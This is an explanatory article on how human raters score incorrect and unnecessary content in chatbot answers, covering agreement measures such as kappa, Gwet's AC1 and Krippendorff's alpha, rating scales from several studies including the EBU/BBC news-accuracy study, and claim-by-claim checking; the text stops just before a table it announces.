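# How human raters score incorrect and unnecessary content in chatbot answers, and how they are calibrated across languages

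## What raters judge and how their agreement is measured

A chatbot answers questions in free text, and anyone who builds or studies one needs a way to tell how good the answers are. A common way is to ask people, the raters, to read a sample of answers and grade each one. Two of the things they grade are how much of the answer is wrong and how much of it should not be there. Chatbots also answer in many languages, so a rating project may need grades for answers in Hindi, Romanian or Icelandic as well as English, and some of its raters will read the language they are judging imperfectly. The people who run the project therefore train the raters and check that the same answer gets the same grade from each of them. This work is rater calibration. (In AI research "calibration" more often means the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a separate subject.)

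A multiple-choice test needs no raters, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. But a program can misjudge answers that are even slightly freer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave language models mathematics and logic questions and told them to put the final answer inside a box in the text. When asked for only the final answer, one large Qwen model scored 11.4% on grade-school mathematics under a strict rule that accepted answers only in that format. The same replies scored 40.2% under a looser rule that also accepted right answers in the wrong format. The model had mostly written the bare number without the box. Three of the authors then checked a sample by eye, including 215 replies that had failed the strict rule but passed the looser one, and judged 98.1% of those 215 to be correct.

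Most of those answers were a single number, letter or word. A paragraph on how a country joined the European Union has no single correct wording to match against, and it can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a grader has to read it. The grader can be a language model, called a model judge, but checking a model judge also requires human grades.

### Three faults in one short answer

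A chatbot might be asked, "In which year did Finland join the European Union, and which countries joined at the same time?" and answer, "Finland joined the European Union in 1993, together with Sweden. Finland has more than 180,000 lakes."

The year is incorrect content, since Finland joined in 1995. Incorrect content covers statements that are false, misleading or outdated, such as "the United Kingdom is a member state", which was true until 2020. The sentence about lakes is true but unnecessary. Unnecessary content is material the question did not call for, whether true or false, and some studies call it extraneous, irrelevant or superfluous. The answer also does not mention Austria, which joined in 1995 too. This is an omission, something the answer needed but left out.

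The categories are often harder to separate than they are in the example. A false remark about the lakes would be both incorrect and unnecessary, and raters need an instruction on whether to count it twice. "Together with Sweden" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean Sweden alone, so one careful rater might record the missing Austria as an omission while another, equally careful, marks the phrase as misleading.

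Studies also differ in what they check an answer against when they grade correctness. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts graded summaries that a language model had written of Italian court judgments. Their guidelines define correctness as the absence of anything that is not in the source document, and completeness as the inclusion of everything relevant in it. By that definition, the answer would lose marks for correctness for mentioning the lakes, even if what it said was true, unless they were also in the source. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Their raters gave one grade for groundedness (whether the knowledge base supports the answer) and another for correctness (whether the answer is accurate). Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues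 (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, used separate yes-or-no items for factual accuracy, hallucinations (made-up content) and keeping to an appropriate scope in an Icelandic service that answers questions about the EU. Because "correctness" grades can measure different faults in different studies, a reader has to look up the definitions before comparing them.

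### Grades, raters and the difference between agreement and accuracy

Raters can give a pass or fail, or they can use an ordinal scale, whose grades are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. A scale for incorrect content might run from 0 (nothing wrong) to 3 (mostly wrong). Each grade normally has a level description, a written definition of when to give it. The step from 0 to 1, from a clean answer to one with a single error, may matter far more to a user than the step from 2 to 3, although both are one point.

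A native rater judges answers in their native language. A second-language rater judges answers in another language, which they may read very well or only passably. Studies do not always separate the two groups. For example, in *Beyond Factual QA*, Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026) recruited three "native or fluent" speakers per language to grade questions and answers in English, Chinese, Hindi and Romanian.

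Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two raters believe the same wrong date, both will pass an answer that gives it, and their agreement will be perfect. The same happens when two second-language raters misread an idiom in the same way. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, explains that agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but it doesn't show that the scheme captures what it is supposed to. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and an answer that really is ambiguous can lower it. A second rater is enough to measure agreement, even if no one knows the right grade. Measuring accuracy requires reference items, which are answers whose grades were fixed in advance by someone the project trusts.

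### Percent agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of answers with the same grade from both raters}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

Its weakness is that some agreement would occur even if the raters never read anything. If both hand out a pass nine times in ten, they will coincide most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts that luck:

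$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_{Ak}$ is the share of answers to which rater A gives grade $k$, and $p_{Bk}$ is the same share for rater B. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned grades at random but in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

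Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 0 against a 3 counts no more than a 2 against a 3. On an ordinal scale that throws information away. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, and the quadratic version does so by the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,p_{Ai}\,p_{Bj}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got grade $i$ from rater A and grade $j$ from rater B. The top of the fraction is the average squared disagreement that occurred, and the bottom is the average to expect by chance.

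Suppose two raters grade ten answers from 0 to 3:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Raters A and B differ on three of the ten answers (3, 5 and 10), so percent agreement is 70%. Rater A used the four grades 3, 2, 2 and 3 times respectively, and rater B used them 2, 2, 4 and 2 times. Chance agreement is therefore (3×2 + 2×2 + 2×4 + 3×2)/100 = 0.24, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.61. Quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared size of each disagreement. All three disagreements are one grade wide, so the average squared disagreement across the ten answers is 0.3. The average expected by chance is 2.5, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3/2.5 = 0.88.

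If rater B had instead given answer 3 a 3, where rater A gave it a 0, percent agreement would still be 70% and plain kappa would barely move, from 0.61 to 0.60, but quadratic weighted kappa would drop from 0.88 to 0.59. When it matters that one rater calls an answer clean while the other calls it mostly wrong, only the weighted figure will show it. Weighted kappa assumes that the steps between grades are equal, so it penalizes a 0 against a 1 as much as a 2 against a 3. Linear weights, which grow with the distance between grades rather than its square, give 0.76 for the original table, so a "weighted kappa" is hard to interpret unless its weights are named.

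### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa handles exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows more, but it treats the grades as unordered labels and requires the same number of ratings for every answer. Rating projects rarely meet that last condition, because raters leave and most answers are read by one or two people from a larger pool.

Krippendorff's alpha handles both problems. It compares the disagreement among all available pairs of grades for the same answer with the disagreement expected if the grades were shuffled across answers. It works with any number of raters, with missing grades, and with ordered grades. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. With squared distances, alpha for the ten answers above is about 0.89, close to the weighted kappa.

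The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in the grades comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions, which can give different results for the same grades. If rater B always gave one grade more than rater A, a consistency ICC would be 1, because both raters put the answers in the same order at the same spacing. An absolute-agreement ICC would be lower, because it also counts the constant gap between the raters (their difference in severity). An ICC can also describe either one rater's grades or the average of several raters' grades, and it is always higher for the average when the agreement is real.

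Farinas and colleagues show that these measures can differ widely on the same grades. Three raters scored 43 answers for correctness on a scale of 0 to 2, and all three gave the same grade to 55.8% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.519, the average of the pairwise linear-weighted kappas was 0.60, and ordinal alpha was 0.687. The raters had often split between a 1 and a 2, and Fleiss' kappa penalizes a one-point difference as much as a two-point difference. For groundedness, where 89.7% of the grades were unanimous, the measures were much closer (0.848 for Fleiss' kappa, 0.894 for alpha).

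### When errors are rare

The grades in the ten-answer example were well spread, but the grades for good chatbots are not. If most answers contain no error, most grades are the same, and kappa behaves in a way that surprises people.

Suppose two raters pass or fail 100 answers for incorrect content. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each fails 4 that the other passes, so they agree on 92%. Each rater passes 94 answers, so chance agreement is 0.94×0.94 + 0.06×0.06 = 0.887. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If each rater had failed half the answers, with the same eight disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

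Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kilem Gwet's remedy was a different estimate of chance. His coefficient AC1 has the same form as kappa, with

$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - P_e'}{1 - P_e'}, \qquad P_e' = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of grades and $\pi_k$ is the share of all ratings, averaged over the raters, that went to grade $k$. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, this chance term can never exceed 0.5. It is largest when the grades are evenly spread and shrinks towards zero when nearly all of them are the same. In the example $\pi$ is 0.06 for a fail and 0.94 for a pass, which makes the chance term 0.113 and AC1 about 0.91.

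| | Errors rare | Errors in half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters fail | 2 | 46 |
| Only rater A fails | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B fails | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The two chance terms in each column add up to 1, as they do for any pass-or-fail grading in which both raters fail the same share of answers. When most answers get the same grade, kappa is based on the assumption that chance could explain the agreement, while AC1 is based on the assumption that chance had little to do with it.

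Which assumption is right depends on the raters and cannot be determined from the formulas. One argument for AC1 is that two careful people who pass 90 good answers have not been guessing, so it seems harsh to treat their agreement as chance. AC1 became popular partly through its use in medicine, where many conditions are rare. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compares the two coefficients on personality-disorder diagnoses for 67 patients.

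AC1 can be high even when one rater does no work. Suppose rater A reads 100 answers properly and fails 6, while rater B passes them all unread. They agree on 94% of the answers. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is about 0.94, higher than the 0.91 for the two raters in the first example, who did read the answers. In that example, rater B failed only two of the six answers that rater A failed, so kappa's 0.29 is a less misleading measure of whether the raters find the same errors than AC1's 0.91.

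With so few failures, however, the ratings of a single answer can change kappa substantially. Kappa would have been 0.16 if both raters had passed one of the two answers they both failed, and 0.39 if both had failed one more of the answers they both passed. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement figure, and for rare errors kappa means little without one.

Verbal labels for these scores add to the confusion. A widely used scheme by Landis and Koch calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything above 0.81 "almost perfect". Under this scheme, the same 100 answers show fair agreement by kappa and almost perfect agreement by AC1. Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Textbooks still give similar ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*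 (2026), for example, describes 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1 at all, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa.

### Rare errors in published ratings

The pattern appears regularly in ratings of AI output. Of the 449 Icelandic answers in the study by Einarsson and colleagues, 82 had more than one reviewer. On the item "no hallucinations", the reviewers agreed 73.5% of the time. AC1 was 0.66, Fleiss' kappa was −0.21 and alpha was −0.14. Einarsson and colleagues attribute the negative values to the paradox and rely on AC1, but call the whole analysis exploratory because of the small overlap. Their account of the arithmetic is right, but the figures also indicate that the reviewers flagged hallucinations in different answers. Assuming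 two reviewers per answer, which is roughly the case, an alpha of −0.14 with 73.5% agreement is possible only if almost no answer got a fail from both.

In the study by Piccioli and colleagues, two experts graded the form of 28 legal summaries (readability, grammar, terminology) on a five-point scale. They gave the same grade to 78.6% of the summaries and were never more than one grade apart. Weighted kappa was −0.11, while AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was 0.98. The grades can be reconstructed exactly from the published averages. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5, and on each of the other six, one expert gave a 4 and the other a 5. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is uninformative when grades bunch up like this, which seems fair for 28 items. But AC2 is not very informative here either. With squared weights on a five-point scale, a one-grade difference still earns fifteen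 sixteenths of full credit, so if one expert had given every summary a 4 and the other had given every summary a 5, AC2 would still be about 0.88. The grades do support the modest conclusion that both experts thought nearly all the summaries were well written.

Bhalerao and colleagues chose AC2 over alpha because they expected skewed ratings. On their five-point scales, AC2 ranged from 0.67 for Romanian down to 0.26 for Hindi.

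The human check in Ariel and colleagues is the most useful published case because it has a third rater. Raters A and B each judged whether the same 100 model outputs matched the reference. They agreed on 84.0% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. Someone who knew about the paradox might well have attributed the low kappa to the skew and not investigated further.

Rater C then read the same outputs. Raters A and C agreed on 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.96. Working back from the kappa formula, chance agreement was about 0.74 for A and B and about 0.70 for A and C, so the skew was nearly the same for both pairs and did not prevent A and C from reaching a high kappa. Of the 16 outputs on which A and B disagreed, C agreed with A on 14 and with B on one. Rater C was the study's first author and so not entirely neutral, but none of the raters had seen the automatic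 verdicts.

The sample also contained outputs that both automatic scoring rules had marked wrong, and these worked much like reference items. Rater A accepted 1 of 23 as correct, rater B accepted 12 of 27, and rater C accepted 0 of 26. Replacing rater B with rater C changed the study's headline figure, the share of looser-rule passes that the raters confirmed, only from 95.3% to 98.1%. The AC1 of 0.82 alone would have given no reason to recheck rater B's grades.

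## Grading the whole answer for incorrect content

The simplest way to measure incorrect content is to have a rater read the whole answer and give it one grade. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists grade the general accuracy of 2,709 chatbot answers this way for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). If those answers contained ten factual claims on average, grading every claim would have required about 27,000 verdicts. Giving one grade per answer saves less than tenfold the work, because a journalist should still check every claim before calling an answer "completely accurate". It is quicker because the journalist doesn't have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, or write down a verdict for each.

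A whole-answer grade can also reflect how much an error matters. The rater guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human judgements that NVIDIA released for training language models, include an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024. One response names Spain, on July 13 in Munich, and the other names England, on July 14 in Berlin. Spain won, on July 14 in Berlin, so the first response contains two errors and the second only one. Counting errors would favour the second response, but the guidelines tell raters to prefer the first because it correctly names the winner, which is all the user asked. Giving each error a weight could fix the count, but a rater who has just read the question and the whole answer is well placed to judge directly how much the errors matter.

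Developers also need a single score for each response at some point. NVIDIA's raters compared two responses to the same prompt and recorded which was better and by how much. The guidelines tie this preference to the grades. For example, a gap of two or more points in overall helpfulness makes one response "much better". Wang and colleagues used these comparisons, which numbered more than 40,000, to train reward models. A reward model predicts which response people would prefer, and developers use its scores to steer a chatbot's training. The model has to give each response one score, so if raters had listed separate faults instead, someone would still have had to reduce the list to a number.

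### NVIDIA's five levels

The HelpSteer3 guidelines ask for several grades per response, and the first is for "correctness/completeness". In shortened form, its levels are:

| Grade | Label | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfectly correct | Nothing false or misleading, and no necessary detail missing |
| 4 | Mostly correct | A little information missing, but nothing misleading or made up |
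| 3 | Partially correct | True and false information mixed, perhaps with some details missing |
| 2 | Slightly correct | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 1 | Not correct | Everything false, or the task not attempted, or the response irrelevant |

On this scale, a small omission lowers a response from 5 to 4, but a drop from 4 to 3 normally requires a false or misleading statement. Either fault is enough for a grade of 2.

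The earlier question asked when Finland joined the European Union, and with whom. One chatbot answers, "Finland joined in 1995", which is true but ignores half the question. Another answers, "Finland joined in 1993, together with Sweden and Austria", which covers both parts but gets the year wrong. The second answer is a 3. The first is missing too much for a 4 but contains nothing false, so it fits no level exactly, and many raters would also give it a 3. Yet a user can see that the first answer is incomplete and ask again, while they have no reason to doubt the year in the second.

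Average scores don't show the difference either. A chatbot that earns a 4 for every answer has the same average as one that alternates between 5 and 3. The first leaves small gaps in every answer but misleads nobody, while the second is flawless half the time and probably says something false the other half.

NVIDIA's raters also tick boxes, which keep the faults apart. One box is for incorrect information and another for missing key information, and there are boxes for a missed requirement, an unwarranted refusal and outdated content. Anyone who has the ticks can tell the two Finland answers apart. (Irrelevant information counts against a separate clarity grade, and length has a scale of its own.)

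Raters tick a box for outdated content, but they deduct marks only if the response doesn't date its information. If a user asks how often Spain has won the Euro, a response that lists 1964, 2008 and 2012 loses marks because Spain won again in July 2024, the cut-off date in the guidelines. If the response gives the same list "as of July 2021", the rater ticks the box but deducts nothing. Without this rule, careful raters would disagree about whether the dated list is correct.

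### Doctors' scales from 2023

Two medical studies from ChatGPT's first year graded errors and omissions separately. Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, asked 33 physicians to write questions in their own specialties and grade ChatGPT's answers. The accuracy scale had six levels:

1. completely incorrect
2. more incorrect than correct
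3. about equally correct and incorrect
4. more correct than incorrect
5. nearly all correct
6. correct

Completeness had its own scale, with levels for incomplete, adequate and comprehensive answers. The two grades had a correlation of only 0.4 across the 180 answers in the main set, so a single combined grade would have lost a good deal of information. However, the completeness scale has a drawback for measuring unnecessary content, because an answer counted as comprehensive only if it added information or context beyond what the physician expected, and 53% of the answers did.

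The accuracy levels depend only on how much of the answer is correct, regardless of the harm an error could cause. A long answer about a drug that gets everything right except the dose is "nearly all correct", so it scores 5 out of 6.

Rogasch, Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, used a scale that graded errors partly by their possible consequences. Three nuclear medicine physicians graded ChatGPT's replies to 25 tasks about PET/CT, a type of medical scan. For appropriateness, a reply got a 1 if it met the standard of the information that a hospital department's own staff give patients, a 2 if minor aspects were incorrect or inconsistent, a 3 if the inconsistencies affected relevant aspects, and a 4 if major aspects were incorrect and the reply was potentially harmful. On this scale the wrong dose would get a 4. The physicians graded missing information on a separate four-level scale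 for helpfulness.

A scale based on consequences is better for most purposes, because people who measure incorrect content usually want to know whether an answer could mislead someone. However, it requires the rater to know more. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, for example, the rater must know that the dose is wrong and also what would happen to a patient who took it.

### Levels, middles and "don't know"

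A scale with more levels can record finer differences, but raters may not be able to tell the levels apart. Johnson and colleagues had two physicians independently grade 44 answers about melanoma and immunotherapy. Their agreement on the six-level accuracy scale, measured by kappa, was 0.3. Merging the levels in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6) raised kappa to 0.5. For 60 answers about common conditions, merging raised it from 0.4 to 0.5.

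Merging levels can never lower percent agreement, because two identical grades stay identical. But it also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise or fall. Kappa rose here, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between adjacent grades such as 5 and 6. The evidence is weak, since the confidence intervals for the melanoma answers were 0.1 to 0.6 before merging and 0.2 to 0.8 after.

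The merged scale also loses the distinction between a correct answer and a nearly correct one. In the main set, 39% of the answers got a 6 and 58% got a 5 or a 6. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use the chatbot would want both figures. A project can keep the distinction by collecting the fine grades and measuring agreement with a weighted kappa, which applies only a small penalty when one rater gives a 5 and another gives a 6.

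Designers also disagree about whether to include a middle grade. Rogasch and colleagues chose four levels so that raters could not choose a neutral grade and the results would split easily into good and bad. But some answers are half right. Two raters who see such an answer the same way may have to guess which side to put it on, and if they guess differently, one will pass it and the other will fail it. A scale with an even number of levels can still have a middle grade. The scale used by Johnson and colleagues has six levels, and grade 3 is for answers that are about half right.

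A middle grade is also a poor substitute for "don't know". Without a separate option, some raters will give the same middle grade to answers in which they found both good and bad and to answers they could not check. The journalists in the EBU study could choose "don't know" when rating general accuracy, and did so for 41 of the 2,709 answers (1.5%). The share was 4.8% for the accuracy of direct quotes, and 10% for Gemini's quotes. Gemini also had by far the worst sourcing of the four assistants tested, so the journalists may often have had nothing to check its quotes against. NVIDIA's scale has no "don't know", but NVIDIA tells raters in its guidelines to skip whole tasks that they are not equipped to judge, such as those that require another language or, outside the coding tasks, an understanding of code.

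Raters can count omissions under several criteria. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), experts graded paragraphs by eight chatbots about sensitive topics in 15 countries. They gave each paragraph separate grades from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, and counted one-sided omissions under balance. This keeps omissions mostly out of the factuality grade, but that grade also covers the precision of dates, figures and names, so a vague paragraph with no errors could still lose marks.

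The overall score is harder to defend because it is an unweighted average of the four grades. A polished but invented account of history might get 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 4 for balance and 1 for factuality. Its overall score would be 3.75, not far below the averages for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico, which were 3.88 or slightly less.

| | Levels for incorrect content | Middle grade | "Don't know" | Where omission counts |
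|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 6 | Grade 3 is an even split | No | Separate three-level scale |
| Rogasch and colleagues | 4 | No | No | Separate four-level scale |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | "Partially correct" | No, but raters skip unsuitable tasks | Same grade |
| EBU | 3 | "Some issues", meaning minor errors | Yes | Separate question on context |
| Dragomir and colleagues | 5 | Grade 3 | No | Mostly under balance |

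Using separate scales still doesn't completely distinguish omissions from errors. Fact checkers at Full Fact, a British charity, graded chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it. The answers lacked only a caveat, but without it they were false for many potential readers. Raters therefore need an instruction for such cases, and a sensible one is to treat an omission as incorrect content whenever it leaves the reader believing something untrue.

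### The EBU and BBC study

The most extensive use of a short scale is a study by the EBU and the BBC, which involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organizers chose 30 news questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, the broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The Finnish broadcaster Yle did this twice, in Finnish and in Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers and a possible total of 2,760. Without the refusals, failed attempts and answers that no one had time to grade, there were 2,709.

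The graders were 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters, who did not know which assistant had written which answer. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so a story that developed later could not count against it. For general accuracy they chose between these grades:

- **No issues:** the answer is completely accurate.
- **Some issues:** it contains minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader.
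- **Significant issues:** it contains inaccuracies that could materially mislead the reader.
- **Don't know.**

Other questions, with the same grades, covered direct quotes, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context.

Whether an error could materially mislead is a good test because it is about consequences and uses words that any journalist understands. It is less clear for borderline errors. An error that would fool one reader in twenty "could" mislead, but most of the time it "would not", so it fits both descriptions.

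Journalists may also have in mind someone other than the person who asked. In an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had reopened it while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called this "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said that it would lead to an editorial complaint. The error is serious for a newsroom, but a reader who only wanted to know what had happened to Sullivan might not care.

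To help the journalists apply the test in the same way, the organizers supplied written and video briefings, definitions of every grade, and examples for each question of how "some issues" differed from "significant issues". Coordinators at each broadcaster then briefed their own journalists.

Project teams at the broadcasters then rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, to see whether the evidence was clear and the grade right. The central team also reviewed the data. This kind of check can remove false alarms, but it is not designed to find errors that the journalists missed. For example, if 100 answers contain a seriously misleading error, the journalists might catch 80 of them and mistakenly mark 30 sound answers as having significant issues. A perfect check of those 110 answers would remove the 30 false alarms and leave 80, which is 20 fewer than the true number.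 The 20 missed answers would remain among those with lower grades, which the checkers have no particular reason to review. The teams did compare similar cases when they noticed inconsistencies, and may have found a few missed errors that way. Still, if the checkers applied the test correctly, the published share of significant issues is more likely to be too low than too high.

The methodology appendix gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same grade. The figure would be especially useful because the graders' employers had a stake in the result. The EBU argues in the same document that AI assistants damage publishers' reputations and draw away their readers.

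The common scale did allow a comparison over time. BBC journalists found significant accuracy problems in 31% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 25% of 237 answers from 2025. With samples of that size, the six-point drop could easily be chance. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, which is much harder to attribute to chance, although the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in 2024 and free versions in 2025.

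### Where to draw the line

The study's best-known result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue of some kind. Including minor issues, the figure is 81%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants wrote the answers.

The appendix shows the same effect for accuracy alone. On the general accuracy question, 464 answers had significant issues, 840 had some issues, 1,364 had none, and 41 got a "don't know". A headline could correctly give the error rate as 17%, counting only answers with significant issues, or 48%, counting those with some issues too.

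The choice also affects which assistant looks best. In the last column below, an answer scores 0 for no issues, 1 for some issues and 2 for significant issues, and "don't know" grades are excluded.

| Assistant | Significant issues | Some or significant issues | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13.9% | 50.1% | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 45.7% | 0.62 |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 45.3% | 0.65 |
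| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 51.5% | 0.73 |
| All four | 17.1% | 48.1% | 0.66 |

Gemini had the fewest significant issues but many minor ones, so it falls to third when minor issues count too. Perplexity is narrowly ahead on the average score. The gaps are small, and the order might change with a different set of questions. The ranking also depends on a value judgment about how much worse a significant issue is than a minor one. The average treats one significant issue as equal to two minor ones, but there is no particular reason to choose that ratio. On these figures, Gemini ranks first only if a significant issue counts for more than about three and a half minor ones. That weighting seems reasonable for medical advice but perhaps not for sports results.

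The line between "some" and "significant" issues also depends on the raters. If slightly harsher journalists had rated one in ten of the 840 answers with minor issues as having significant ones, the share with significant issues would have risen from 17% to 20%. Publishing the count for every grade, as the EBU did, at least lets readers choose their own cutoff between grades.

The EBU's figure of 20% for significant accuracy problems covers every answer with a significant issue in either general accuracy or the accuracy of direct quotes. Journalists graded direct quotes separately, in the 1,053 answers that contained any, and found significant issues in 128 of them. On its web page for the study, the EBU describes the 20% as having "major accuracy issues, such as hallucinated and/or outdated information", so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the result of the general accuracy question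 alone.

The gap between 17% and 20% comes from answers that contained a serious misquotation but did not get a "significant" grade for general accuracy. Allowing for rounding, these were between 65 and 91 of the 128 answers with a serious misquotation. Some journalists presumably thought the quote question had already covered the problem. Without that question, they might have marked down general accuracy instead, so a grade for incorrect content can depend on the other questions in the form, even when the level descriptions are identical. Gemini's result changes the most when misquotations are included. It had significant general accuracy issues in 14% of its answers, the lowest share of the four assistants, but significant quote issues in 20% of its answers that contained quotes, the highest share. On the combined measure, all four fall between 18% and 22%.

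## Judging single claims, marked passages or yes-or-no items instead

Raters can avoid judging how misleading an error is by answering a narrower question, such as whether Finland joined the European Union in 1993. In the EBU study, two journalists could agree that an answer had a date wrong and still disagree about whether the error could materially mislead anyone.

A list of verdicts is also a better record than a grade because it shows what was wrong. A reader can check "1993: false" in a minute, but would have to recheck the whole answer to find out what "some issues" meant. Anyone who later decides that wrong years should count for more can recalculate every score without going back to the raters.

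Some evidence suggests that raters find a yes-or-no question easier than an overall grade. In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), raters recorded whether a chatbot had stated anything objectively false during a conversation, and also graded the chatbot overall from 1 to 5. In the four languages with two raters, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.74 and 0.84 for false statements and between 0.26 and 0.47 for the overall grade. This comparison favours the yes-or-no question because the overall grade also covered empathy, repetition and other qualities. It would be fairer to compare the yes-or-no question with a 1-to-5 grade for accuracy alone.

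People who grade whole answers may also miss errors. In *WikiChat*, Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) had 40 people chat about a recent topic with either GPT-4 or WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its replies against Wikipedia. The users gave fairly close average ratings, 3.4 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for WikiChat. But when graders checked the claims one by one, they found that Wikipedia supported 42.9% of GPT-4's and 97.9% of WikiChat's. Unlike the users, the graders had evidence to check against, so judging single claims instead of whole answers explains only part of the difference.

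### Checking an answer claim by claim

The WikiChat evaluation is a clear early example of the full procedure:

1. GPT-4 rewrote each reply as a list of claims that made sense on their own, leaving out opinions. "She was born in 1926" would become "Queen Elizabeth II was born in 1926".
2. A search system found five Wikipedia passages for each claim.
3. Three crowdworkers independently read the passages and judged the claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify from them. The majority verdict stood.
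4. If the verdict was "not enough information", the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves, in case the search system had missed the right passage.
5. The chatbot's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

To qualify, the crowdworkers had to read instructions with eight examples of special cases, do seven training tasks and pass a test of 22 more. The pass mark was 90%, so a worker needed at least 20 right. The test tasks served as reference items. One of the researchers also audited the workers periodically and added examples and tests.

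*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences instead of claims, which takes less work because nobody has to rewrite the answer. Native speakers judged 2,322 sentences from answers in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Language models had written each answer from five Wikipedia passages. The raters decided whether those passages supported each sentence, ignoring anything else they knew, and whether the sentence was relevant to the question. The first judgment tests faithfulness to a source rather than truth. The researchers also removed questions whose answers change over time, which eliminated most chances for an answer to be outdated.

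In a pilot with ten English answers, three raters labelled each sentence as supported or chose a type of mistake. Agreement was very low, and AC1 was still only 0.45 with a shorter list of mistakes. The researchers then built a flow chart that made every rater reason in the same order. Raters first chose between "supported", "not supported" and "challenging to determine", then gave a more detailed reason, such as a contradiction or a direct paraphrase. The detailed reasons had numbers instead of names because raters could misinterpret the names.

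Agreement on the first choice rose to an AC1 of 0.81. The flow chart probably explains only part of the increase. In the pilot, two raters who rejected a sentence for different reasons presumably counted as disagreeing, whereas under the new scheme they agreed that it was "not supported".

For the main dataset, three raters judged the answers to ten questions per language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues also built a larger set, in which five raters judged every answer and had to choose between "supported" and "not supported". The table gives AC1 for both.

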